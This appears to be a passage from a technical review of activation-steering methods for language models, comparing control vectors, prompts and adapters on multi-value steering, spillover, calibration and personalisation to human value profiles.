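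Reasoning changed by less than 2 percent, far less than the accuracy that Auto Steer lost. One likely reason is that Siu and colleagues screened out vectors that greatly altered the model's responses to ordinary instructions. Without this check, entanglement often more than doubled. Another is that Sprejer and colleagues required long written reasoning, which gives a disturbance more chances to cause a wrong answer.

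The researchers divided effectiveness by entanglement to compare methods. Two methods that remove or replace a direction in the activations, instead of adding one, had the best ratios for harmful answers. But a method that does very little can still have a high ratio. One method scored above 7 for reducing bias in two models even though the reduction was small. Readers need the two numbers behind the ratio, as they do with the ratio for closing the gap to specialists.

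Conditional steering, which applies the vector only when the input seems relevant, often reduced spillover into other behaviors. For harmful requests, it was as effective as unconditional steering and caused much less spillover. It worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions look like ordinary instructions, so the vector was applied too often. Using a vector to adjust a trade-off would face a similar difficulty, since a user who wants more caution usually wants it in every answer, which leaves no inputs where the vector should be off.

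### One strength for every condition

Studies so far have mostly measured steering under the conditions for which it was tuned. *FaithSteer-BENCH* tests whether a steering strength still works after conditions change. For each method, the researchers try several strengths on calibration questions from multiple datasets and choose the one that gives the strongest control. When strengths nearly tie, they prefer one whose neighbouring strengths also did well. They then keep that strength fixed and check whether the method controls the behaviour, whether the model keeps its general ability, and whether control survives changes such as a new role or template in the prompt, a translation, or encoded text.

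Results on the first check alone varied widely by model and method. On questions about hallucination, Llama-2-7B-Chat chose the desired answer 58 percent of the time without steering. CAA raised this to 84 percent, but a principal-component vector lowered it to 28 percent. Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 50 and 56 percent with every method. Every published accuracy in these comparisons is a multiple of 2 percent, which suggests about 50 questions per test. With that many questions, the standard error would be around 7 points, so the Qwen results would be compatible with no effect, while the Llama changes would be too large to be chance.

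Changing the prompt weakened some of the gains. A new role in the prompt lowered CAA's control score on Llama-2-7B from 0.78 to 0.67, still above the unsteered 0.59. Gemma-7B's score fell less, from 0.80 to 0.75. CAA also left general ability almost unchanged on the Llama models, while the principal-component methods caused larger and more consistent losses. All the tasks are multiple-choice, so they would not reveal the repetition and invented facts that appeared in the summaries.

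The calibration rule maximises control without considering general ability, which the researchers check only afterwards. In the invented example with a gain of 0.10α, the rule would pick the highest strength available, although any strength above 2.5 is worse for someone who values control and helpfulness equally. A method could fail the second check at the chosen strength but pass at a slightly lower one.

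### Giving each method the same chance

To compare control vectors fairly with prompts, testers should give both the same tuning effort. If a vector is tested at 14 strengths, the prompt should get 14 versions, ranging from a mild request to a forceful one with examples. The contrasting texts used to build the vector can also be used to write the prompt and to train an adapter. Matching the number of attempts doesn't fully equalize the effort, because a person can write a much better prompt after reading the first results, while a sweep of strengths runs unattended. Testers can therefore also set a budget of working hours and computing time.

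Evaluators should choose the control vector's strength and the prompt's wording using the same trade-off function, on questions they don't use for scoring. The scored questions should include open-ended writing as well as multiple choice.

The comparison is also meaningful only if the prompt is strong enough. One way to check is to compare the two methods at the same amount of change. For Llama 70B, testers would look for a prompt that raises the style score to about 3.57, as Auto Steer did, and then see whether the model still answers more than 73 percent of the questions correctly. If no prompt raises the score that far, the vector can change the style more than prompting can, and users can decide whether the extra change is worth the lost accuracy.

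## Several control vectors at once: steering four values in answers about climate

To get a particular balance of several objectives, a user usually needs several control vectors, which can interfere with each other. Pan and colleagues worked on this problem in September 2026, using questions about climate change. In their method, the user chooses weights for four values, for example (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), and a program converts the weights into steering strengths.

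### Four values out of twelve

Pan and colleagues began with 1,255 climate questions from the question-and-answer network StackExchange and 12 candidate values from moral psychology and environmental ethics. A DeepSeek language model labelled each question with the values it involved. The team then merged values that tended to occur in the same questions.

| Value | What it combines | Share of questions |
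|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Factual precision and evidence | 91% |
| Technology and economics | Efficiency, innovation | 38% |
| Social justice | Present-day fairness, care, democratic process, liberty | 28% |
| Future ethics | Fairness to later generations, precaution, ecology, resilience | 49% |

Values that occur in the same questions may still conflict. A question about a carbon tax can involve both liberty and fairness, and an answer that stresses one may play down the other. Because liberty is grouped under "social justice" in these four values, a user cannot ask for it without the rest of that group.

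Each value's control vector is the average difference in Llama-3.2-3B's activations between a persona committed to that value and a neutral prompt, scaled to length 1.

### Why plain addition leaks

The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines between the four vectors ranged from 0.54 (accuracy and social justice) to 0.87 (social justice and future ethics). Pan and colleagues attribute this overlap to a shift that all four share, from neutral to opinionated text.

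Suppose there are only two directions, with a cosine of 0.7, and a user requests (1, 0), meaning all of the first value and none of the second. Plain addition moves the activations one unit along the first direction, which also moves them 1 × 0.7 = 0.7 units along the second. The distances moved along each direction, called projections, are therefore (1, 0.7) instead of the requested (1, 0). Doubling the strength gives (2, 1.4), with the same proportion of leakage.

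The remedy uses the Gram matrix G, a table of the cosines between every pair of directions. Here it has 1s on the diagonal and 0.7 in the other two places. If w is the weight vector and α the list of strengths, the projections are Gα. Setting α = G⁻¹w, where G⁻¹ is the inverse of G, makes the projections equal w exactly. For this request:

- the strength of the first vector is 1 / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ 1.96;
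- the strength of the second is −0.7 / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ −1.37;
- the projection on the first direction is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 ≈ 1;
- the projection on the second is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 ≈ 0.

The program therefore adds more of the first vector than plain addition would and subtracts some of the second. The total change to the activations is 1.40 times as long as with plain addition, and would be about twice as long at a cosine of 0.87. With all four climate vectors, the published cosines imply that a request for social justice alone adds about 4.7 units of the social justice vector and subtracts about 3.1 of future ethics and 1.2 of technology and economics.

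### What the net steering effect rewards

A DeepSeek judge compared the steered answers with the unsteered ones. Ties counted as half a win, so a win rate of 50 percent means no change. The target effect is the steered answers' win rate on the requested value. Pan and colleagues call the average win rate on the other three values "spillover." The net steering effect is the target effect minus the spillover.

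The main test used 200 questions and requested one value at a time. Differences may be off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Vectors | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona vectors, plain addition | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Persona vectors, with the correction | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |
| Probe directions, plain addition | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8 points |
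| A different layer for each value | 50.6% | 49.1% | 1.5 points |

The corrected vectors raised emphasis on the requested value by only 6.8 points above chance. Compared with plain addition, they increased the target effect by 1.6 points and cut spillover by 6.5, so most of the improvement came from less emphasis on the other values.

That reduction may not be an improvement. Pan and colleagues write that each request should leave the other three values unaffected, which would put spillover at 50 percent, and plain addition came closer to that. With the correction, the other values fell by 7.1 points on average, slightly more than the requested value rose. Some of that drop may be unavoidable, because answers were limited to 256 tokens and saying more about one subject leaves less room for others.

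In one example, accuracy was the requested value and a tenant asked how to get a landlord to install better insulation. The plain vectors produced an answer about cost savings and property value. The corrected ones produced advice to inspect the walls, take photographs and measure the insulation. A separate rating of accuracy rose from 3 to 5 out of 5, and the rating for technology and economics fell from 3 to 0. The model followed the weights, but a tenant trying to persuade a landlord might have wanted the financial argument.

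The net steering effect can be positive even when steering fails on its target. In the corrected test, requests for future ethics had a target effect of 48.8 percent, just below chance, but a net effect of 2.7 points because the other values fell further.

The net steering effect, averaged over all four requests, is how much better the right setting scores than a randomly chosen wrong one, because each spillover is also a score from a wrong setting. For example, the spillover onto accuracy when someone requests social justice is the score that a user who wanted accuracy would get from the social justice setting. Making the wrong settings worse therefore raises the average.

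Steering gain compares the matched settings with a stricter baseline, the best fixed setting. It can be calculated by treating the win rate on each value as an objective score, using the detailed results, which count individual votes instead of majorities. With the correction, the four matched settings total 228.2 and the best fixed setting, the accuracy vector used for every request, totals 213.9. The steering gain is 14.3 points, or 3.6 per request. Without the correction, the totals are 219.5 and 212.0, so the gain is 7.5 points, or 1.9 per request. By this measure the correction still helps, but it adds 1.7 points per request instead of 8.1.

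### Exact geometry, inexact text

The correction separates the four directions exactly, but only at the layer where the program adds the vectors. Later layers transform the activations in ways that the Gram matrix does not describe, so the model may still write more about social justice even when the projection on that direction is zero.

The probe directions in the table come from classifiers that detect which values a question involves. They are almost at right angles to one another, but the control they gave was only about as specific as that of the uncorrected persona vectors. Overlap between vectors therefore can't be the only thing that limits specificity.

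The corrected vectors also had a larger net effect on questions that involved the requested value (21.5 points) than on the rest (8.2 points). Steering seems to strengthen an existing theme more easily than it introduces a new one.

Another uncertainty is how hard each method pushed. The published cosines imply that the correction makes single-value changes 1.3 to 2.2 times as long, or 1.8 times on average. The paper does not state whether the team shortened them to match plain addition. If not, part of the gain could come from stronger steering. A small test on 20 questions gives some reason to worry:

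| Method and strength | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 26 (used in the main test) | 68.1% | 63.7% | 4.4 points |
| Plain, 45 | 74.4% | 62.7% | 11.7 points |
| Corrected, 26 (used in the main test) | 73.8% | 63.3% | 10.4 points |
| Corrected, 45 | 80.0% | 47.3% | 32.7 points |

Plain addition at 45 is 1.7 times as strong as at 26, and its results almost match those of the corrected vectors at 26. If the lengths were already equal, the fair comparisons are between rows with the same strength, and the correction won at all five strengths tested. The figures from 20 questions are too noisy to settle this, but running plain addition at the same length on all 200 questions would settle it. The paper also does not explain why the win rates are well above those of the main test.

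### Mixed requests, but only equal weights

The method's main attraction is that it accepts unequal weights, such as (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0), but Pan and colleagues never tested them. Besides single values, they tested three pairs, two groups of three and all four values together, on 100 questions each. They later tested two pairs on 50 questions. For pairs, the net effect is the average win rate on the two requested values minus the average on the other two.

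| Requested pair | Cosine | Plain addition | Corrected | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, social justice | 0.54 | −5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Accuracy, future ethics | 0.55 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |
| Accuracy, technology and economics (later run) | 0.62 | −0.5 | 5.5 | not tested |
| Technology and economics, future ethics | 0.76 | 0.5 | −1.3 | 6.0 |
| Social justice, future ethics (later run) | 0.87 | 15.5 | 3.5 | not tested |

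The correction helped when the two requested vectors were fairly distinct and hurt when they were close. One likely reason is that leakage between two requested values is useful. When the cosine between the vectors is 0.87, adding half a unit of each without the correction gives a projection of 0.94 on both, because each vector also pushes along the other. The correction reduces both projections to the requested 0.5. Pan and colleagues instead attribute the harm to the large opposing strengths needed to separate similar directions. They propose a softer correction for similar vectors but have not tested it on generated text.

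Over the five mixed requests in the main run, the average was 1.9 points with the correction and −2.6 without, but the difference was not statistically significant. A second measure covered the pattern across all four values, where a score of 1 means that emphasis rose on the requested values and fell by the same amount on the others. It averaged 0.28 with the correction, −0.30 without, and 0.58 for a prompt that named the requested values. But this measure depends only on which weights are above zero, so it would treat (0.7, 0.3, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.7, 0, 0) as the same request.

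A proper test would hold two values at zero, move the other two from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9) in small steps, and check whether emphasis shifted steadily from one to the other. Until someone runs this test, we know only that the vectors can select values, not whether they can set a ratio between them.

### More values, other models and human readers

As the number of values grows, the vectors overlap more. With eight values, plain addition had a net effect of −3.5 points, so it raised the unrequested values more than the requested one. The corrected vectors had a net effect of 9.0 points. With all 12 original values, the net effect was 6.0 points for plain addition and 17.8 for the corrected vectors. Each test used 50 questions.

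Effects were smaller on Llama-3.1-8B, where the correction raised the net effect of the persona vectors from 1.0 to 3.4 points. On Qwen2.5-7B, the net effect rose from 2.5 to 7.2, but requests for future ethics had negative effects with and without the correction. The team also built a set of medical ethics values, for which the net effect rose from 2.5 to 14.2. Most of that gain came from the value "evidence", and the result for duties of care got worse.

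The writing stayed fluent under steering. GPT-4o rated the fluency of the unsteered answers 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for the plain vectors and 4.00 for the corrected ones. Raters had to ignore content, so the ratings would not reveal invented facts or lost reasoning ability, problems that other control vectors have caused.

Pan and colleagues also had four annotators compare 240 pairs of answers. The annotators and the DeepSeek judge agreed moderately well, but the pattern of results differed. On requested values, the annotators chose the steered answer 33 percent of the time with the correction and 15 percent without it. On other values, they chose it 14 percent of the time with the correction and 12 percent without it, although Pan and colleagues had expected the correction to lower that rate. Chance is not 50 percent here, because ties stay in the total without counting as half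 a win. The human comparisons therefore support a stronger effect on the requested value, but not the reduced spillover onto other values that made up most of the gain according to the DeepSeek judge. The paper does not report how often the annotators preferred the unsteered answer, which might have revealed such a reduction.

### A sentence in the prompt does about as well

A one-sentence instruction to emphasise the requested value had a net effect of 16.9 points on the 200 questions, compared with 14.0 for the corrected vectors, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect of prompting depended heavily on wording. On a subset of 50 questions, the same instruction scored 12.6, a version that included a description of the value scored 21.5, and a persona such as an environmental justice advocate scored 29.2. The corrected vectors scored 15.3 on that subset.

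The persona's lead doesn't prove that prompting is better, because the vectors might also have improved with tuning, as the higher strengths in the small test suggest. The generation settings also differed. The prompted model sampled tokens with some randomness and could write up to 200, while the steered model always took the most probable token and could write up to 256.

The two methods worked better together than alone. On 100 questions, the simple instruction scored 17.1 and the corrected vectors 12.9. The instruction plus vectors at half strength scored 27.7, with about the same fluency as the vectors alone. A developer could name the values in the prompt and use the vectors to adjust their proportions, although that adjustment depends on unequal weights, which remain untested.

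### Setting a value instead of pushing towards it

Adding a vector moves every activation by the same amount. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues, October 2026) proposes parametrised steering, which instead moves each activation to a chosen position. For each trait, −1 corresponds to the average activation for texts without the trait and 1 to the average for texts with it. If the chosen position is 1, a token already at 1 does not move.

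They also choose a usable range of strengths for each vector, which gives the scale a more consistent meaning. For a vector that encourages power-seeking answers, the model's behaviour changed at strengths between about −0.6 and 0.5 and levelled off or reversed outside that range. They rescale this interval to run from −1 to 1.

Setting two overlapping traits one after the other causes a new problem, because the second adjustment changes the projection set by the first. Suppose the earlier directions have a cosine of 0.7, the activations start at zero, and the target projections are (1, 0). Setting the first projection to 1 raises the second to 0.7. Setting the second back to 0 then lowers the first to 0.51. In the opposite order, the result is (1, 0.7).

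To avoid this, Ogasawara and colleagues describe each activation by its coordinates, meaning how many units of each control vector it contains, plus a remainder that stays unchanged. Changing one coordinate does not affect the others, so the order of the changes no longer matters. But it can still change the activation's projections onto the other control vectors, as the example shows.

| Method | Units of each vector | Resulting projections |
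|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | (1, 0) | (1, 0.7) |
| Setting the first projection, then the second | (1, −0.7) | (0.51, 0) |
| Setting coordinates | (1, 0) | (1, 0.7) |
| Inverse Gram matrix | (1.96, −1.37) | (1, 0) |

Setting coordinates gives the same result as plain addition here only because the activations start at zero. If they already contained half a unit of the second vector, setting coordinates would remove it and plain addition would leave it in place. Pan and colleagues' correction also cancels the part of the first vector that points towards the second value, which neither of these methods does.

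Ogasawara and colleagues tested pairs of traits on Llama 2 7B, measuring each trait by the difference between the model's internal scores for two multiple-choice answers. For strongly overlapping pairs, they measured how much one trait's score varied as they changed the strength of the other. The average variation fell from 1.51 with plain addition to 0.83 with coordinates. Coordinates also roughly doubled the range over which they could move a trait, from 1.55 to 3.22 with the other trait at −1 and from 1.79 to 3.51 with it at 1. Parametrised steering without coordinates already reached 3.22 and 3.04. Most of the extra range therefore came from setting a trait's position instead of adding a vector, and the coordinates mainly removed the effect of the order in which the traits were steered.

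A test with sycophancy and warmth shows how much entanglement can remain. Unsteered, the model preferred the sycophantic answer in 85 percent of cases and the warm one in 61.5 percent. The researchers steered it toward less sycophancy and more warmth, as someone might want from a therapy chatbot. Plain addition and the new method both reduced sycophancy to 51.5 percent, but warmth fell instead of rising, to 30 percent with plain addition and 43 percent with the new method.

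### Rotation, gates and non-linear control

Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, published in June, combine several traits in one rotation. At each token, their program does the following.

1. It measures how far the activation points away from each requested trait. Traits that the activation already favours get a gate of 0, and the others get a gate equal to the size of the opposition.
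2. It adds up the trait directions, weighted by their gates, to get one target direction.
3. It splits the activation into a part that lies within the space of the trait directions and a part outside it.
4. It turns the first part to face the target without changing its length, and leaves the second part alone.

As an invented example, suppose two traits are at right angles and a token's activation has projections of −0.2 and −0.6 on them. The gates are 0.2 and 0.6, so the target gives the second trait three times the weight of the first, and the rotation changes the projections to 0.2 and 0.6. Because rotation preserves the activation's length, no trait can dominate just because its vector is longer. An optional extra push helps when the activation contains too little of a trait for rotation to have much effect.

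The gates also make *ORBIT* a poor fit for trade-offs that a user requests, because the mixture depends on which traits the current token lacks. A user can steer toward or away from a trait, but the method as described has no setting for a ratio such as 70 percent caution to 30 percent brevity.

Ghasemi and colleagues tested up to three traits at a time on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used two datasets, one of conversational tones such as "expert" and "concise" and one of personality traits such as empathy and humour. They report that *ORBIT* beat plain vector addition and a trained method called K-Steering, and kept the text more coherent.

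The main score, geometric gain, is the geometric mean of the sizes of the changes in the requested traits. Gains of 4 and 1 on two traits give √(4 × 1) = 2, while 2.5 and 2.5 give 2.5, so balanced gains score higher for the same total. If any trait fails to improve, the score becomes negative. A gain of 4 with a loss of 1 therefore scores −2, and a gain of 9 with the same loss scores −3, even though the second outcome is better. Readers need to see the separate changes as well. The score also covers only the requested traits, so it doesn't measure spillover into others.

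K-Steering, which Oozeer and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets the steering direction vary from token to token instead of assuming one fixed direction per trait. As Ogasawara and colleagues describe it, the method trains a single non-linear classifier to recognise all the traits from the model's activations. While the model writes, the method calculates which small change would raise the classifier's scores for the requested traits and shifts the activations that way. According to Ghasemi and colleagues, the drawback is that adding or replacing a trait requires new labelled data and retraining.

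MAT-STEER, by Nguyen and colleagues (2025), also needs training. It learns a vector for each trait and a gate that decides how strongly to apply that vector at each token. The training favours gates that act on few tokens and vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Nguyen and colleagues reported gains of 8.5 to 12 percentage points on tests of bias, toxicity and truthfulness. Ogasawara and colleagues compared these with gains of 6 to 15.5 points for their own method, but could not reproduce the earlier data split or adapt the code. Their unsteered model already scored 89 percent on the toxicity test, while the unsteered model used for MAT-STEER scored 48.1 percent, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

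### When plain addition is enough

The vectors for some pairs of qualities overlap so little that they need no correction. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) steered four Llama and Qwen models towards another language and shorter answers, adding each vector at the layer where it worked best on its own. The two vectors were roughly at right angles, and both could take effect at once. The combination became less reliable in later layers, where the cosine between the vectors was higher.

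Pan and colleagues applied their value vectors at different layers, but this did not help, and their version scored only 1.5 points. The vectors overlapped by similar amounts at every layer, so separating them by layer did not remove the overlap. A developer can calculate the cosines between the vectors before generating any text and use them to decide whether plain addition is worth trying.

Low overlap still does not guarantee a good answer. In one of Kang and colleagues' successful examples, the model is asked how vaccines protect people and what herd immunity is. The steered reply is short and in German, as requested, but it has grammatical errors, omits herd immunity, and says little more than that vaccines prevent infection.

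## One set of human value profiles, steered by prompt, activations and training

Pan and colleagues compared their vectors with prompts but not with trained models. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested prompts, control vectors and trained adapters on the same questions with the same targets. They took the targets from real people's survey answers, whereas Plastic Labs' persona test used stereotypes.

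### From a questionnaire to two targets

A nationally representative sample of 959 Americans filled in a 57-item questionnaire based on Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how similar that person is to them. The answers give scores for 19 values, such as achievement, caring and tradition. Poole and Jahanbakhsh subtracted each respondent's own average from their scores, so a positive score means that a value matters more to that person than their values do on average.

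The final set has 152 profiles, eight for each value that can rank first, chosen to differ as much as possible. This makes the profiles a demanding test, but averages across them describe unusual people better than typical ones.

The questions are first-person dilemmas that GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini wrote for 132 pairs of values. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, where neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, and the two values in each pair came from different quarters of the circle. Three GPT models checked the dilemmas, and the final set has 1,501. In one, the narrator has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but three older neighbours rely on the narrator for medicine deliveries, and a sister with newborn twins needs help with late-night feeds. In a sample of 10,000 opening messages from real users to chatbots, 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of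 those involved a conflict of this kind.

Suppose a user, Ana, asks about the residency. A language model marks each value as central to the question (1), partly relevant (0.5) or irrelevant (0). A program multiplies each mark by Ana's score for that value and keeps the two values with the highest products as targets.

| Value | Ana's score | Relevance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources (wealth) | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
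| Self-directed action | 1.2 | 1 | **1.2** |
| Achievement | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Dependability | 0.6 | 1 | **0.6** |
| Caring | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Personal security | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Wealth is Ana's top value, but it drops out because the question doesn't involve it. Taken literally, though, the formula can make an irrelevant value a target. This happens if only one relevant value has a positive score, because an irrelevant value's product of 0 then ranks above all the negative ones.

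### Eight conditions and four kinds of score

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B in eight conditions. The three baseline conditions were no personalisation, a prompt with the user's age, gender, political affiliation and ethnicity, and a prompt with the full profile sorted into five levels of priority. The targeted prompt names the two targets and up to two relevant values with negative scores, which the model should treat as less important. For Ana, those are caring and personal security.

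The other conditions used control vectors or adapters, each with and without the targeted prompt. Poole and Jahanbakhsh made one vector and one adapter for each value from about 137 pairs of contrasting answers. The program applies the vectors or adapters for the two targets together. In every condition except the unpersonalised one, the model answered 132 new dilemmas for each of the 152 profiles, giving 20,064 answers per condition.

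GPT-4o mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, from 1 to 6. For example, an answer to Ana might get 6 for self-directed action, 5 for dependability, 4 for achievement, 3 for caring and 2 for personal security.

- **Rank correlation** compares the order of these ratings with the order of Ana's scores, using only the relevant values. It runs from −1 to 1 and is 0.9 here, because only achievement and dependability have changed places.
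- **Top-value overlap** divides the number of values that appear in both top lists by the number that appear in either. The top two in Ana's profile are self-directed action and achievement, so the overlap is 1/3.
- **Jensen-Shannon divergence** converts the scores and the ratings into shares that add up to 1, and measures how far the two sets of shares lie from their average. It reflects the size of the differences as well as their order, and 0 is a perfect match.
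- **Logical quality** is a GPT judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the reasons support the recommendation.

| Condition | Rank correlation | Divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap | Top-3 overlap | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 0.176 | 0.224 | 0.367 | 0.530 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 0.172 | 0.224 | 0.368 | 0.530 | 3.95 |
| Full profile | 0.292 | 0.152 | 0.337 | 0.445 | 0.573 | 3.64 |
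| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 0.141 | 0.348 | 0.500 | 0.594 | 3.81 |
| Vectors | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.322 | 0.481 | 0.587 | 3.46 |
| Vectors and prompt | 0.478 | 0.133 | 0.402 | 0.563 | 0.625 | 3.16 |
| Adapters | 0.377 | 0.139 | 0.335 | 0.500 | 0.602 | 3.70 |
| Adapters and prompt | 0.522 | 0.126 | 0.412 | 0.608 | 0.637 | 3.41 |

The targeted prompt beat the full profile by 0.080 on rank correlation, with a 95 percent interval from 0.069 to 0.090. The other published intervals for rank correlation are about as narrow. They may be too narrow for new dilemmas, because the statistical model assumes that switching methods has the same effect on every dilemma and profile.

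Poole and Jahanbakhsh say the targeted prompt did better because it selects the values that matter for the question and contrasts them with those that matter less. The contrast seems essential. In a test on half as many answers, removing the list of less important values and naming only the two targets lowered the rank correlation from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as the 0.292 from the full profile, which lists all 19 values.

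Demographic details made almost no difference. That may be partly because the profiles were chosen for their diversity, which could make age or political party less predictive of values than in the general population.

The comparison does not include the best fixed setting. Every answer already has value ratings, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh could find that setting without generating new text by scoring the answers written for one user against everyone else's profile.

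### Alone and on top of the prompt

The next table shows how the vectors and adapters compare with the targeted prompt and, separately, what they add when combined with it. It includes a second experiment on Qwen3-8B.

| Change from the targeted prompt | Rank correlation, Llama | Logic, Llama | Rank correlation, Qwen | Logic, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors instead | −0.036 | −0.35 | −0.198 | −0.25 |
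| Adapters instead | +0.005 | −0.11 | −0.292 | +0.49 |
| Vectors added | +0.106 | −0.65 | +0.002 | −0.74 |
| Adapters added | +0.150 | −0.40 | +0.052 | −0.19 |

The vectors alone did worse than the prompt on both models, in line with *AxBench*. The published tests do not include this comparison, but on Llama the difference of 0.036 is more than three times the usual margin of about 0.01. The vectors were more useful when added to Llama's prompt, though they lowered the logic score more than the adapters did and raised the rank correlation less. On Qwen they added almost nothing. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tuned the Qwen vectors less thoroughly, so this result is weaker evidence against the method.

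The published answers about the residency illustrate what a lower logic score can mean. The user ranks achievement and self-direction highly. The answer with vectors alone recommends the residency without mentioning the neighbours or the twins. The answer with both vectors and prompt warns that "staying with the residency" could mean missing a chance to create something important, then recommends taking the residency.

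### A strength chosen with equal weights

To choose the steering strength, Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested several strengths and arrangements of layers. They picked the combination with the highest value of

0.5 × logic + 0.5 × value gain.

Value gain is the increase in the target values minus the increase in the opposing ones, compared with the unsteered model. The program rescales both parts before adding them. The search selected a strength of 1 using a separate set of 132 dilemmas, so it did not tune the vectors on the final test.

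This formula is a trade-off function with weights (0.5, 0.5), so the experiment tests the vectors only at the strength that suits an equal balance. With more weight on value gain, the search might have chosen a higher strength, and the vectors might have come closer to the adapters on rank correlation, with a further loss in logic.

The same steering strength also applied to all 19 values, with and without the prompt. Because the prompt already shifts the answers, a lower strength might have been enough when the two were combined, as with Pan and colleagues' half-strength vectors. The adapters had no comparable search, but they were retrained once. The first versions, trained on short answers, gave advice that was too brief and ignored the trade-offs, so GPT-4o expanded the training examples.

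Weighting rank correlation and logic equally also changes the winner of the final comparison. With both rescaled from their full ranges to run from 0 to 1, the targeted prompt scores 0.69, both adapter conditions 0.68, the unpersonalised model 0.66 and both vector conditions 0.64. By this measure, the vectors are worse than no steering. Adding adapters to the prompt raises the combined score only if rank correlation gets more than 57 percent of the weight.

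But this result depends on how the judge rates logic. In a check with 52 people, the average logic rating was 4.04 for the targeted prompt and 3.88 for adapters with the prompt. The judge rated the same answers 3.88 and 3.41. With the human ratings, adapters with the prompt score higher than the targeted prompt at equal weights, 0.74 to 0.72. The human ratings are noisy, since people agreed with one another even less than they agreed with the judge. The check also did not include any answers steered by vectors.

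### Users who value power

Final scores were lowest for users who put personal interests first, especially those who most value dominance (power over people). The table shows Llama's rank correlations for three groups of users.

| User's top value | No personalisation | Targeted prompt | Vectors | Adapters and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Achievement | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
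| Preservation of nature | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

Poole and Jahanbakhsh conclude that these self-enhancement values are the hardest to steer towards, probably because Llama's training favours caution and concern for others. But with adapters and prompt, the dominance group gained 0.45, more than the 0.37 for people who care most about nature, and it still ended lowest because it started so low. Achievement fits the conclusion better, with a gain of only 0.32.

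Logic scores were also lower when both targets concerned the user's own interests. These answers scored 2.78 with vectors and prompt. With the targeted prompt alone, they scored 3.68, compared with 3.86 when both targets concerned other people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge penalizes the values themselves, since the prompt changes the emphasis but not the model's reasoning. But a model may also be worse at arguing for status than for kindness.

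In longer conversations, a steered model can drift back to its default values. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) steered three models, including the same Llama 8B, while another model played the user for ten turns. When the steering and the user pushed in opposite directions, the side that matched the model's default value prevailed on average in 39 of 48 cases. Even when a system prompt and the user both pushed Llama 8B towards power and away from universalism (concern for all people and nature), the model favoured power at first but favoured universalism again by the seventh turn.

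Vectors held their direction better in that test, but could make the text incoherent. Steering Llama 8B towards universalism with a standard control vector cut its coherence score from 93 to about 24 out of 100, even though universalism was already the model's default. The exact turn at which a model changes sides is uncertain, because Liscio and colleagues tracked values with an only moderately accurate classifier on the models' activations. Still, a test with one answer per dilemma cannot detect such drift.

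### Whether the adapters are specialists

A specialist for Ana would be a model trained on her whole profile, or at least on her balance between independence and dependability. Each of the 19 adapters was instead trained to express one value, and the program combines two of them for an answer, so the result is closer to the blends in Rewarded Soups.

The adapters do not set a high standard either. If they were used as the specialists, the targeted prompt's specialist gap would be 0.005 on Llama and −0.292 on Qwen. The negative figure reflects the weakness of the Qwen adapters, which reached a rank correlation of only 0.249, more than the quality of the prompt.

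The project page *Value Alignment* describes something closer to a real specialist, a model fine-tuned on answers to a value survey so that it takes on a complete profile. Training such models for even ten of the 152 profiles would give the adjustable methods a proper comparison. The models would need testing first, because a model that learns to answer a questionnaire as Ana would may not give advice that suits her.

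### GPT models on every side

GPT models wrote the dilemmas, checked them, expanded the adapters' training examples and scored the answers. As in Plastic Labs' test, a method could therefore score well by matching how GPT models interpret a value.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured a related bias. They trained small models on text from GPT-4o or Gemini, then had GPT-4o and Gemini judge the results. Each judge favoured the model trained on its own text, by an average of 23.6 percent on their measure. The bias fell to 8.9 percent when the judge was a different model from the same series. It was 5.2 percent when the small models were trained with DPO, the method used to train the adapters here, and disappeared when the small model was only given examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. The bias was generally larger on subjective questions.

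These figures suggest that adapters are more exposed than prompts, but the risk here may be smaller than in Li and colleagues' tests. GPT-4o wrote both the preferred and the rejected answers in the adapters' training pairs, so its general style gave neither answer an advantage. The logic judge also rated the adapters' answers lower than people did, so there is no sign that it favoured them.

The value ratings are harder to trust. In a second check, 51 people compared answers with and without the targeted prompt. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the target values 4.62 with the prompt and 4.44 without it, and they saw almost no change in other values. The prompt moved the right values, but people noticed only a small difference, even though the prompt nearly tripled the rank correlation. The check left out vectors and adapters, so the evidence that these express a user's values better than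 the prompt comes entirely from GPT-4o mini.

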